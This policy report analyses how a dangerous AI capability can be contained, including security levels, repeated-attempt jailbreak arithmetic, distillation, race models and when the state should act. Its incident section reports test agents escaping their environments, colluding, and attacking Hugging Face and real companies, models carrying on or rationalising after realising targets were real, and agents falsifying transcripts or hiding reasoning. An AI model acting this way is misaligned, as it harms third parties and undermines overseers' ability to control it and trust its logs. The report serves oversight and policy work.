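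On a strict definition, the containment window closed that day, because people without approval could use the capability. The harm was probably small. The users apparently had no hostile aims, and they did not have the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. But Anthropic had not chosen these users, and a criminal with the same contractor's access could have used the model for attacks.

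Evidence that an account is being misused is split between two organisations. The holder sees the account's activity, while the partner knows whether the person using it is on its staff and has permission. Someone has to compare the two records for every partner and every contractor a partner lets in. RAND's SL3 requires suppliers to be as secure as the laboratory itself, which is hard to achieve with about fifty approved organisations.

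The laboratory's own staff are also a risk. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level. Evidence of this risk would be in access records and reports from colleagues. The laboratory controls the access records, but a colleague can go directly to an official if the law protects people who do so. An official can also ask how many people can copy the weights without anyone else's approval, and at SL3 the answer should be none.

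### Safeguards and copying through answers

RAND's security levels do not cover misuse by people with legitimate access to a model. A laboratory could therefore reach SL5 and still have a customer use the capability by getting the model to do what it should refuse.

An essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge argues that refusals and filters are too weak for the most dangerous capabilities because a single success is enough. For example, if a safeguard blocks 99.9% of attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 3,000 times has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. But real attempts are not independent, and a holder that monitors its users can close an attacker's account long before the 3,000th attempt.

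The essay's argument is strongest for a secret that the model can reveal in one answer. It is weaker for an attack on a company network, which takes dozens of steps. If the attacker needs the model's help with each step, the safeguards have many chances to stop the attack.

The best evidence of whether a laboratory can keep a capability in is how long skilled testers need to get round the safeguards on the current version of the model. Any competent outsider can measure this if the model is on sale, but only the holder and those it invites can do so if the model is contained. In that case, only the holder can see whether real users are getting round the safeguards.

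A rival can also copy part of the capability through distillation, by training its own model on the original model's answers. RAND lists distillation among its 38 routes, but the experts it consulted agreed only that its feasibility was very uncertain. If the holder contains the model, a rival first needs an approved account. The holder could look for large numbers of systematic queries, and SL3 limits how many queries one login can make. Outsiders can only compare the two models' behaviour, which is weaker evidence because developers also learn from the same public sources. Outsiders therefore cannot easily settle the US government's accusation that Moonshot distilled Anthropic's Fable.

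### Models that attack outsiders during tests

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models with reduced safeguards. It had meant to isolate the agents (running copies of a model, each carrying out a task) from one another. But between 8 and 13 July, about 1,200 of them exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

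These figures come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), conducted for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the main driver of the incident was a research model that the company used only internally. Withholding the model from the public did not protect Hugging Face from it.

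Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warning signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. The Stack's *OpenAI released the full Hugging Face report* dates unreported misbehaviour by agents to late May, about six weeks before the attack.

After OpenAI disclosed the attack on 21 July, Anthropic searched its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, said that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that ran the test environment.

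- **Opus 4.7** took login details from one company and gained access to several hundred rows of its live data. It realised that the company was real and carried on.
- **Mythos 5** published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems, and used login details from one of them to get further into a security company. It had considered whether the internet was real and talked itself out of it.
- **An internal research model** broke into a third company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the target was real.

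Anthropic considers these incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment. It contrasts them with OpenAI's case, in which the models exploited an unknown flaw to get out. The distinction matters for deciding what to fix, but both cases are containment failures, because a model that the laboratory thought it had sealed off attacked real organisations.

The earliest incidents dated from April, so they went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, found all three cases by the next day and notified the organisations on 27 July. It had reached two of them by the time it published, and neither had detected anything itself.

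Spot checks would probably have missed the incidents too. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, and only six were involved in the incidents. An inspector who read 1,000 of them at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of the six.

The records may be unreliable. Wijk and colleagues found that agents falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, though only on a small scale. In November, Business Today relayed reports that some advanced models were hiding their reasoning or giving misleading explanations of it. Inspectors therefore need logs that the model cannot change, and RAND's SL4 requires hardware protection for such logs.

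The METR investigation also shows what outsiders can learn by invitation. OpenAI let the investigators work on its premises for six days and gave them over a thousand unredacted transcripts. But it set the dates they could examine, excluded earlier incidents and its plans for repairs, and could redact any non-public information. The investigators said that, except where they noted otherwise, the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions.

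They took no payment, but OpenAI let them use its models for free. They also acknowledged that not wanting to discourage companies from inviting outsiders had influenced some of their judgement calls in drafting and redaction. An official with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about being invited back.

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* sets out a plan to prevent a repeat, covering containment, monitoring, alignment and incident response. Someone outside the company still has to check whether the plan works. METR wants independent investigators to establish whether particular training runs caused the misbehaviour and whether the planned fixes address the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that this would require deep access and could take weeks or months. Meanwhile, Axios' *AI's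 agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) concluded that laboratories could no longer guarantee that agents would stay inside their test environments.

### When the capability is an idea

Some dangerous capabilities can be used without the model that produced them. If a model discovers a fast way to break an encryption scheme, the method may fit on a few pages, and anyone who understands those pages can use it. The companies that disclosed cryptographic discoveries to the US government in late 2026 had to contain results of this kind as well as models.

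Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, studied the related problem of how to protect ideas for building better models. These are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Experts told them that some of the most valuable ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. They regarded spying through people, including staff who talk carelessly, as the most serious threat.

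A rival that hears such an idea still needs chips, data and engineers, but the leak shortens the window by speeding up its work. Better algorithms have halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months, so a rival that obtained a year of this progress would need about a third as much computing power.

The Algorithmic Bridge argues that a mathematical breakthrough, unlike the atomic bomb, can be used almost as soon as it is known. The Soviet Union obtained details of the American bomb design before the first test, but still took four years to build its own. The essay's claim is too strong for a mathematical method that needs a huge computer or months of engineering. But if the method runs on an ordinary computer, the window for containing it can end as soon as one outsider hears the key step.

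The essay offers some reassurance that locking up the model would stop others from reproducing these results, because no human could find them unaided. But locking up the model does not help if the result leaks or if a rival's model can find it too. Rivals could learn where to point their models even from a rumour that a method exists. The holder also has to keep its own model contained, because anyone who can question it might get the same result.

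A leaked idea leaves little evidence, because a laboratory can log who opened a document but not what an employee said at dinner. The main defence is compartmentalisation, dividing information so that few people know any one part and hardly anyone knows the whole. At the highest levels of protection, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call for isolated facilities, vetted staff, travel restrictions and even living quarters on site. Some of these take years to set up, so a laboratory that has just made a dangerous discovery cannot wait for them. It can still tell very few people about the discovery, and those responsible for defence should assume that the period in which only the laboratory has the capability may already be ending.

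### A checklist for an outside official

An official who has to judge a holder's claim of containment could ask these questions:

| Question | Evidence to ask for | What an outsider can see without access |
|---|---|---|
| Which attackers can the laboratory stop from stealing the weights? | An independent team's check against RAND's measures | At most the laboratory's own claim |
| Can anyone copy the weights alone? | The access list and approval records | Nothing, unless an insider speaks up |
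| How fast can data leave the machines that hold the weights? | A measured limit that the hardware enforces | Nothing |
| Who is using each approved account? | Logins matched to partners' staff lists | The staff lists, if partners cooperate |
| How long do skilled testers need to get round the safeguards? | Test results for the current version | A good deal if the model is on sale, otherwise nothing |
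| Is a rival training on the answers? | Query records for each user | Similarities between the two models |
| Can a model under test reach the internet? | A direct test of the network and a search of all the logs | Attacks that victims notice and report |
| Who knows the dangerous result? | A list of names and the date each person learned it | Nothing until someone uses or publishes it |
| How long did the last failure go unnoticed? | The dates of the failure, its discovery and the warning to victims | Whatever dates the holder or the victims publish |

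Without access to the laboratory, an official cannot check where the weights are, who can reach them, what an unreleased model does in tests, or whether the logs are complete. An official with access could check most of these things, but could not reliably detect a skilled theft by a state or a private conversation about a mathematical result.

A holder's statement that it knows of no breach is weak evidence that none has happened, unless it also explains when and how it last checked. Until late July, Anthropic could honestly have said that it knew of no such break-ins by its models, although the first had happened in April.

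## How several small laboratories change the case

To check one holder's containment, an official needs access to its logs, staff lists and test results. With five holders, the official needs that access at all five, and a failure at any one ends the containment window. The number of holders therefore matters even if all of them are careful. It also affects how careful they are, because they compete with each other, and small laboratories have some reasons of their own to release a capability.

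### Why careful holders still add up

If each holder independently has a 5% chance of releasing a dangerous capability, the chance that at least one of *n* holders releases it is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. This is 5% for one holder, about 23% for five and about 64% for twenty.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) explains how such mistakes arise among people who all want the best for everyone. Each of *N* agents can take some step alone, such as publishing a dangerous result, and wants to take it only if its true value to the world is positive. Nobody knows the true value, so each agent estimates it with a random error. If the step is harmful, each agent has some chance *p* of overestimating its value enough to take it anyway, and the chance that at least one agent does so is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. In the paper's example, the true value is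 −1 and the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. This makes *p* about 16%, so with four agents the chance that at least one takes the harmful step is about 50%.

Nobody in this model is selfish or biased. The average estimate of a large group tends to be close to the truth, but the outcome depends on the most optimistic estimate, which rises further above the truth as the group grows. One historical case is the hydrogen bomb. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how it worked, and each kept the secret. Then staff at the magazine *The Progressive*, who believed that nuclear secrecy was fuelling the Cold War, pieced together the mechanism and published it.

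In practice, some laboratories are more careful than others. If four laboratories each have a 1% chance of releasing the capability and a fifth has a 20% chance, the chance that at least one releases it is again about 23%. Without the fifth laboratory, it is about 4%. An official with limited time should therefore look for the least careful laboratory first.

The laboratories' decisions are also not independent. They use similar tests, so one misleading result can fool them all. Suppose there is a one-in-ten chance that a flawed test makes the capability look harmless to everyone. If that happens, each laboratory has a 50% chance of releasing it; otherwise, none does. Each laboratory's overall chance of release is still 5%, but the chance of at least one release is now only about 10%, whether there are five holders or twenty. If the test does fail, though, several laboratories are likely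 to release at once. Similarity may also make each laboratory less careful. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that firms are more likely to rush to deploy too early when their technologies are more alike.

Communication helps if a laboratory that has overlooked a danger can learn of it from the others. But sometimes the information is itself dangerous. A laboratory that asks nineteen others whether to publish a method for breaking encryption has already spread the method. The laboratories that have such information may also not know which others have it.

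A rational agent can correct for the curse without talking to anyone. Auction bidders bid less if they know that the winner has usually overestimated the prize, and a holder can reason in the same way. Its decision to release matters only if all the others have decided against release, which is evidence that it has misjudged the danger. In the model of Bostrom and colleagues, a lone agent should act on any positive estimate, but each of four agents should act only if its estimate is above 1. In the example with a true value of −1, this cuts the chance of a mistaken release from 50% to 9%. If the true value is +1, the chance that somebody acts is still 94%. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* makes the related point that whether the curse affects an agent depends on how it reasons. But a holder can correct for the curse only if it knows roughly how many others there are.

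The other remedy is a norm of deference, where each holder keeps its own opinion but lets somebody else decide. The table shows the results of different rules when each holder has a 5% chance of favouring release.

| How the holders decide | Chance of a release, 5 holders | 20 holders |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone, independently | 23% | 64% |
| Each alone, all relying on the flawed test described above | 10% | 10% |
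| One named holder decides for all | 5% | 5% |
| Majority vote of independent opinions | 0.1% | practically 0 |

Even an arbitrary rule works, such as Bostrom and colleagues' example of letting the tallest person decide. In one real precedent, a large group of American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The moratorium held until attendees at a conference at Asilomar agreed on guidelines in February 1975.

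These rules fail if even one holder ignores them, because that holder's own 5% then applies in full. National law has the same weakness across borders, because if each country's laboratories defer to their own government, the most permissive government decides for the world.

Bostrom and colleagues admit that history seems to count against their proposal. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. The essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* takes up this objection. One reply is that people remember the successes of lone dissenters better than their failures. Another is that a vote could include the people affected as well as those able to act. The objection is strong when a leak exposes wrongdoing, but weaker for publishing the weights of a model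 that can write attacks, because someone who has the weights can warn the public without releasing the means of attack.

A single holder that faces five such decisions in succession, with a 5% chance of a mistaken release each time, also has a 23% chance of at least one mistaken release.

### How a race makes each holder less careful

So far, we have assumed that the number of rivals doesn't affect how careful each holder is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why having more rivals might make each holder less careful.

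In their model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds its AI first, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, capability affects who wins more than skipping precautions does.

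They look for a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own:

1. If a team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ.
2. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth *s* × *e*, so the gain is ε*se*/μ.
3. The team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n*, and in that case it now runs an extra risk ε of disaster. The cost is ε/*n*.
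4. Gain and cost are equal when *s* = μ/(*en*). If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety.

The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), which rises with the number of teams. A team in a crowded race is unlikely to win anyway, so it has little to lose by being reckless, but it stands to gain as much as before.

Armstrong and colleagues also solve two other cases, one in which each team knows only its own capability and one in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ = 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

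| What the teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

Having more teams, or more enmity between them, raises the risk here. The risk is lowest when teams don't know how capable they or their rivals are, because a team that knows it is weak, or that a rival is just behind, has a reason to cut corners on safety.

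Extra teams do not always raise the risk, however. If skill matters much more (μ = 5, with *e* = 0.5) and each team knows only its own capability, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to 1.3%. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. If every team's capability is public, the same change raises the risk from 10% to 22%.

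A government can learn what rival developers have in-house without telling them about each other, so its need to know doesn't have to conflict with the finding about information. The effect of such information on developers also varies. *Information Hazards in AI Races* describes earlier work in which a developer that overestimates its rival takes more risk, while one that learns it is far behind may give up the race.

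The model's results depend on several assumptions:

- **The first team takes the whole prize.** If second place also pays well, there is less to gain from cutting corners.
- **Less safety means more speed.** This is plausible for months of testing before release, but less so for security that prevents a costly break-in.
- **All teams draw their capability from the same range.** A new team is therefore as likely to lead as any other, and on average extra teams narrow the gap between the top two. A small laboratory that everyone knows is far behind would leave that gap, and the leader's caution, unchanged.
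- **Only the winner can cause a disaster.** The model leaves out theft, leaks and open-weight releases, so it deals only with danger from the holder.

Later work relaxes some of these assumptions and mostly reaches the same conclusion about the number of competitors. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts them from safety to speed. Above a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching AGI (AI that matches people at most mental work) has a negative expected value. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety, new study finds* that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

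*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives illustrative numbers for a similar race, which runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The 75% chance of catastrophe with three laboratories is an input taken from a published scenario. The model then gives 53% for two laboratories and 81% for four or five. These runs assume that an extra laboratory does not by itself add danger, so the whole increase comes from each laboratory racing harder. When Gan instead gives every laboratory a fixed danger of its own, each may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in his examples.

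The two models differ on how rivals respond to one laboratory's restraint. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues expect rivals to slow down when a firm credibly commits to caution. In Gan's model, the response to a small slowdown depends on how large the winner's prize is compared with what each laboratory keeps regardless of who wins. With two laboratories, the rival slows down whatever the size of the prize. With three, rivals slow down only if the prize is more than 3 times what each laboratory keeps, and with five, more than 15 times. Otherwise, they speed up. If Gan is right, a voluntary slowdown by one laboratory becomes less useful as the number of laboratories grows.

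There is little evidence from real people. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants in a game where a safe choice moved them forward 1 step and an unsafe choice moved them 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices also brought a larger immediate payoff but raised the risk of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum was 90% than when it was 60%, but found no difference.

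Participants were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had done so, and when they were behind, although this analysis was not planned in advance. The first result held up well in data from 338 people. The second was weaker, since the main effect of race position was statistically significant in one full version of the analysis (*p* = 0.048) but not in the other (*p* = 0.113). The setback in the experiment also affected only the player who had taken the risk, whereas a dangerous release affects everyone. The experiment is a reason to watch laboratories that are slightly behind, but we cannot use it to estimate how much more risk they take.

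### How small laboratories differ

A small laboratory may be less able to contain a dangerous model than a large one, even if it is equally well-meaning. A security team, an isolated network for testing and round-the-clock monitoring cost much the same however many customers a company has, so they take up a larger share of a small budget. Having several laboratories also lets a thief choose the least secure one. If each of five laboratories had a 10% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one theft would be about 41%.

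A small laboratory also has more reason to publish its weights. A developer with too few chips to serve millions of people can win users by giving the model away, then earn money from hosting it or adapting it for businesses. Some developers also leave off safeguards. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note that the French company Mistral released some weights without safeguards to "empower users to test and refine moderation". The researchers expect decisions about safeguards to vary more as the number of developers grows, and cite an estimate by others that 29 organisations had already trained models with more computation than GPT-3.

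Small laboratories may also lack contacts in government. Anthropic could brief US agencies before it announced Mythos Preview because it knew whom to call and the agencies had reason to listen. AI laws with size thresholds may not require a small company to report anything, and a company abroad may report to a different government. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which researchers at Chinese institutions helped write, recommends that developers quickly disclose potentially catastrophic risks to their "home governments". If a Chinese laboratory did so, the US and UK governments would depend on the Chinese government to pass on the warning.

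The best-known comparison of companies' safety practices comes from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI. In July 2026, its panel of experts graded nine companies. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (Future of Life Institute, 2026) gave Anthropic the highest grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind with a C each, and gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The previous edition, *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (Future of Life Institute, 2025), graded eight companies. The top three each got a C+ for their safety frameworks, which are their published plans for handling dangerous capabilities, while the other five got between a D+ and an F. Those five also had major gaps in disclosing risk assessments and in their whistleblower policies, according to the full report, *AI Safety Index* (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

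This is evidence of a gap between the three leaders and the rest, but not of a simple link between grades and size or openness. The failing companies include xAI, which is neither small nor short of computing power. Meta came fourth, and Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai passed although they publish their models' weights. The grades also cover governance and transparency, and eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that they do not certify how safely a model performs in use.

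The leading laboratories do not set a fixed standard either. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that reviewers found Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development.

The index does not grade most small laboratories, so officials who rely on it can miss important developers. Moonshot was not among the nine companies graded, although in July its Kimi K3 became the first open-weight model to finish UK AISI's simulated network attack.

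There is also no good direct evidence that competition makes AI companies spend less on safety. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) compares them to early airlines, some of which cut corners on safety when profit margins were thin, but acknowledges a lack of direct studies in AI. It adds that an unsafe release can damage a company's reputation, which is a reason to invest in safety. That reason is probably weaker for a company with little reputation to lose.

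### The case for many developers

*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is an early argument for openness, written in reply to proposals for licensing AI development. Howard argues that a general-purpose model, like a computer or a pen, cannot be made incapable of misuse, so the only way to prevent misuse is to give the public a narrow, monitored service and keep the full model inside the company. But the full model is far more powerful than the service. If AI becomes powerful enough to be a catastrophic threat, he concludes, the few people with full access will have an enormous advantage over everyone else, including the governments that are supposed to regulate them.

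Others will then try to get full access. Some will steal the weights or train their own model, and some will seek jobs in the companies or agencies that control access. Restriction therefore concentrates power without stopping access from spreading. Howard would rather let a large and varied public use the best models to find and counter threats, while the law punishes harmful uses and controls access to sensitive places such as chemical laboratories.

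Events in 2026 supported part of Howard's argument. One company chose which fifty or so organisations could use Mythos Preview to defend themselves, and outsiders gained access through a contractor on the first day. Howard also argued that developing a model cannot be harmful because a model does nothing until someone uses it. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while OpenAI was testing them, before any customer had access to the main model involved. Testing is a kind of use, but a law about medical or industrial applications would not cover it.

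The arithmetic of the unilateralist's curse is an advantage when a step is beneficial, because any one of several agents can take it. If each holder has an independent 20% chance of approving a particular hospital for defensive access, five holders give the hospital a 67% chance of approval by at least one. Several holders can also keep one another from charging defenders too much or favouring friends. This argument for having many developers holds even if none of them publishes weights.

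Having many developers also avoids a single point of failure. If every software maker relied on one model to check its code, any kind of flaw the model missed would remain in everyone's software. Independent teams make different mistakes, and a team that finds a better safety method can show the others that it works. Choi and colleagues add that firms may wait too long to enter a market, hoping to learn from rivals' experiments at no cost. Too few developers would then be experimenting.

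Recent versions of the case rely more on markets. The Civitas Institute argues that protecting incumbents, through either mergers or regulation, leads to stagnation. In its view, a competitive frontier can produce safe AI if customers understand the risks of what they buy, and it cites California's disclosure law, SB 53, as helpful. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) gives this some theoretical support. In its model, competition among the firms that buy access to an AI model generally leads the provider to invest more in safety, because those firms bear costs when the AI model is unsafe.

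But that is competition among a provider's customers, whereas the case for many laboratories concerns competition among providers. It also depends on the customer being harmed. A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital gets what he wants from it, and the hospital may never have bought anything from the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same general point, that companies have less reason to prevent harm to third parties.

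In Gan's model, complete openness would slow laboratories down as much as a common rule would. If every laboratory published its findings about capabilities at once, nobody could get ahead, so racing would gain nothing. Each laboratory's research would also move all of them forward together, so each would bear the full danger that its work added. This requires complete and immediate publication, because a laboratory that published six months late would have a six-month lead and therefore a reason to race.

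The danger in Gan's model is loss of control, and he leaves out foreign rivals. Publishing everything would give attackers the capability on the same day as defenders. Ideal openness would therefore reduce one danger posed by whoever holds the capability, while maximising the danger from its spread.

Which side is right depends on how quickly defenders can use the AI they have access to. Wide access may protect more people than it harms when a patch takes days, but a vaccine takes much longer and leaves the attacker with a long head start. Clymer and colleagues accept that the spread of AI capabilities can strengthen defences and reduce the concentration of power. They still advise caution with AI that can rapidly improve itself to a catastrophic level, until society has been shown to withstand attacks at that level. Bernardi and colleagues want to make openness safer by preparing society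 for it, with measures such as backup systems for critical infrastructure and plans for rapid repair.

The strongest arguments for having many developers, when applied to hacking, support having several holders and giving defenders wide access, but not letting each holder decide alone when to publish weights that nobody can recall afterwards.

### Whether a lag makes small laboratories harmless

Small laboratories matter less if they lag behind the leader by more than the defence time. A laboratory cannot release a capability it does not have, and if small laboratories reach it only after defenders have finished, their releases do much less harm.

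AI becomes dangerous at a fixed level of ability, so a laboratory that is always a year behind the leader still reaches that level a year later. The capability is older by then, but it is just as useful for attacking a hospital that has not installed its security patches.

A laboratory that reaches a dangerous capability late may also be less prepared than the leader was. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to put in place, but in mid-2026 the best open-weight models were only months behind the leading models at hacking. A small laboratory that starts preparing when the leader announces a dangerous capability would therefore reach it long before its precautions were ready.

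A small laboratory might not notice that its model has a dangerous capability. Anthropic knew what Mythos Preview could do because it ran expensive tests. A laboratory that does not test for the capability will see no reason to contain the model, so the 5% chance of release does not apply to it. If it normally publishes its weights, it will publish these too. If one of five holders always publishes, the chance of release is 100%, even if the other four are careful.

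Officials can check whether a small laboratory's lag still protects anyone by running the same test on each of its new models, before release if the developer agrees. In July 2026, Kimi K3's lag still gave protection against browser exploits, but the protection for small, undefended networks was already running out.

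## Deciding whether the state should act

Whether a rival's lag protects anyone depends on how long defenders need, and the same is true of a holder's lead. Attackers can do most damage while they have a capability and those at risk are still unprotected. Call the length of this period the exposure:

exposure = defence time − usable window

If the result is negative, the defenders finish first and the exposure is zero.

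The usable window is the part of the containment window that remains when defenders learn of the danger. Suppose a laboratory gains a capability in January and says nothing until April, and a rival starts selling an equally capable model in July. The containment window lasts six months, but defenders can use only the last three. Clymer and colleagues apply the same reasoning to governments. In their view, how far society can limit the harm depends on how much time passes between a laboratory telling the government about a capability and that capability spreading to malicious or irresponsible people.

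Telling a government helps only once officials pass the warning to people who can act on it. A holder can also warn software makers directly, as Anthropic did through Project Glasswing, which starts the usable window without the government.

A positive exposure is a reason to consider state action, but not enough to justify it. The state should act if the expected reduction in harm outweighs the downsides of acting. It can reduce the harm by shortening the defence time or lengthening the window. Only the months that the state itself adds should count. For example, if every developer would have held its model back for two months anyway, ordering them to do so adds no time.

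### Three illustrative cases

The numbers in these cases are invented. The windows come from the earlier calculation in which each rival is 12 months away on average, and they assume that a rival sells its model as soon as it has one.

If a holder has one rival, the window averages 12 months. If the holder warns defenders on the first day and they need 8 months to repair their software, they finish with 4 months to spare, so there is no exposure and the state does not need to restrict anything. The holder could stay silent for the first 4 months without creating exposure, but each month of silence after that would add a month of exposure.

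With four rivals the window is 3 months and the defence time is still 8, so the exposure is 5 months. Suppose the government pays for extra engineers and orders essential services to install patches first, which cuts the defence time to 5 months. It also gets all five developers to agree to staged access, in which each gives its model only to vetted defenders for the first two months. The window grows to 5 months, which matches the defence time, so no exposure remains. Faster defence alone would have left 2 months of exposure, and staged access alone 3.

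Replacing an encryption method takes much longer, because organisations have to find every place where they use it and coordinate the change with everyone they exchange data with. Suppose this takes 48 months, which is optimistic compared with the White House's 2035 deadline for US agencies, reported in Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat*. The exposure is then 36 months with one rival and 45 with four, so the state has reason to act in either case. Two months of staged access would make little difference, whereas cutting the replacement time by a quarter would shorten the exposure by 12 months.

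| Case | Usable window (months) | Defence time (months) | Exposure (months) | Average exposure if arrival dates are uncertain (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rival | 12 | 8 | 0 | 2.2 |
| Four rivals | 3 | 8 | 5 | 5.2 |
| Four rivals, with state action | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1.1 |
| Encryption, one rival | 12 | 48 | 36 | 36.2 |
| Encryption, four rivals | 3 | 48 | 45 | 45.0 |

The last column allows for the fact that a window rarely lasts exactly its average length. If a rival is 12 months away on average and has the same chance of arriving in every month, there is a 49% chance that it arrives within 8 months. For an average window μ and a defence time *D*, the average exposure is *D* − μ(1 − e^(−*D*/μ)). The single rival that seemed to pose no problem therefore causes 2.2 months of exposure on average. The uncertainty makes little difference for encryption. With state action, the agreement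 guarantees the first two months, so the formula applies only to the other three months of defence.

Going from one rival to four changes whether there is any exposure only if defenders need between 3 and 12 months. If they need a few weeks, they will usually finish in time with either number of rivals, and if they need four years, they will be late with either. The concentration of development therefore determines whether there is any exposure only when the window and the defence time are of similar length. It still affects how long the exposure lasts, since the extra rivals add nine months in the encryption case. But a government facing a four-year replacement can start without finding out how many rivals there are.

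### False alarms and the cost of acting

Earlier months of exposure do more harm than later ones, because defenders protect their systems gradually. Suppose that in the four-rival case the share of unprotected systems falls steadily from 100% to zero over 8 months. When attackers gain the capability after month 3, five eighths of the systems are still unprotected. The first month of exposure then accounts for 36% of the total harm and the last for only 4%. A government can therefore prevent much of the harm without removing the exposure entirely, especially if defenders patch the most important systems first.

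Acting uses public money, deprives users of a model's benefits while it is unavailable, and can do damage if the alarm is false. A false alarm can occur when a holder overestimates what its model can do, or when a capability that looks dangerous in a test is of little use against real targets.

Suppose each month of exposure costs society $200 million if the danger is real. In the four-rival case, state action would then save $1 billion by removing five months of exposure. If acting costs $300 million, it is worthwhile only when the chance that the danger is real exceeds 30%. Officials who put that chance at 10% should not act on that evidence.

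The government should still test the model, even though the programme would not be worth starting without a test. Suppose the test catches nine in ten real dangers and wrongly flags one in ten harmless models. A positive result raises the chance that the danger is real from 10% to 50%, which is enough to justify the programme. Over 100 such reports, the government would run the programme 18 times, and 9 of the dangers would be real. It would spend $5.4 billion to save $9 billion, so the test is worth up to $36 million per report.

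Officials should require more evidence for measures that could do more harm. A false alarm that leads to a test wastes a few weeks of specialists' time, but one that leads to a ban can do far more harm, and a ban that takes the model away from defenders also lengthens the defence time. Repeated false alarms may also make defenders slower to patch the next time, though this effect is harder to measure.

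### What only a state can do

Companies can test their own models, warn software makers and hold a release back without any help from a government. Four things require public authority:

- **Compelling disclosure.** A holder can ask its rivals what they have in-house, but they do not have to answer. A law can require them to tell the government, which ends the silence that shortens the usable window.
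- **Sharing secret intelligence.** Intelligence agencies learn how foreign hackers work and whom they are targeting. They can pass this on to laboratories, which helps to keep the window open, and to defenders.
- **Ordering upgrades.** A software maker can publish a patch, but it usually cannot make a power company install it. A government can, and it can pay for the work.
- **Binding every developer.** An agreement among four companies fails if the fifth ignores it. National law can hold all the developers in a country to the same terms.

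The US government came close to having a standing power to require disclosure from AI companies. Winter and Bullock describe a rule proposed under President Biden that would have required companies building the most advanced systems to report their safety test results and how they protected their model weights. OpenAI and Anthropic suggested changes to the details and asked for secure handling of the reports, but no company that would have had to report objected to the basic idea. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as about five companies each sending an email every few months. The government abandoned the rule after President Trump revoked the executive order behind it.

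Such reporting rules differ from transparency rules, which make companies publish information. Publication lets independent researchers check a company's claims, but attackers and rivals can also learn what to look for from a public description of a dangerous capability. A confidential report can go into more detail. US states can require reports too, but Winter and Bullock think the states generally lack the capacity to handle secret technical material securely.

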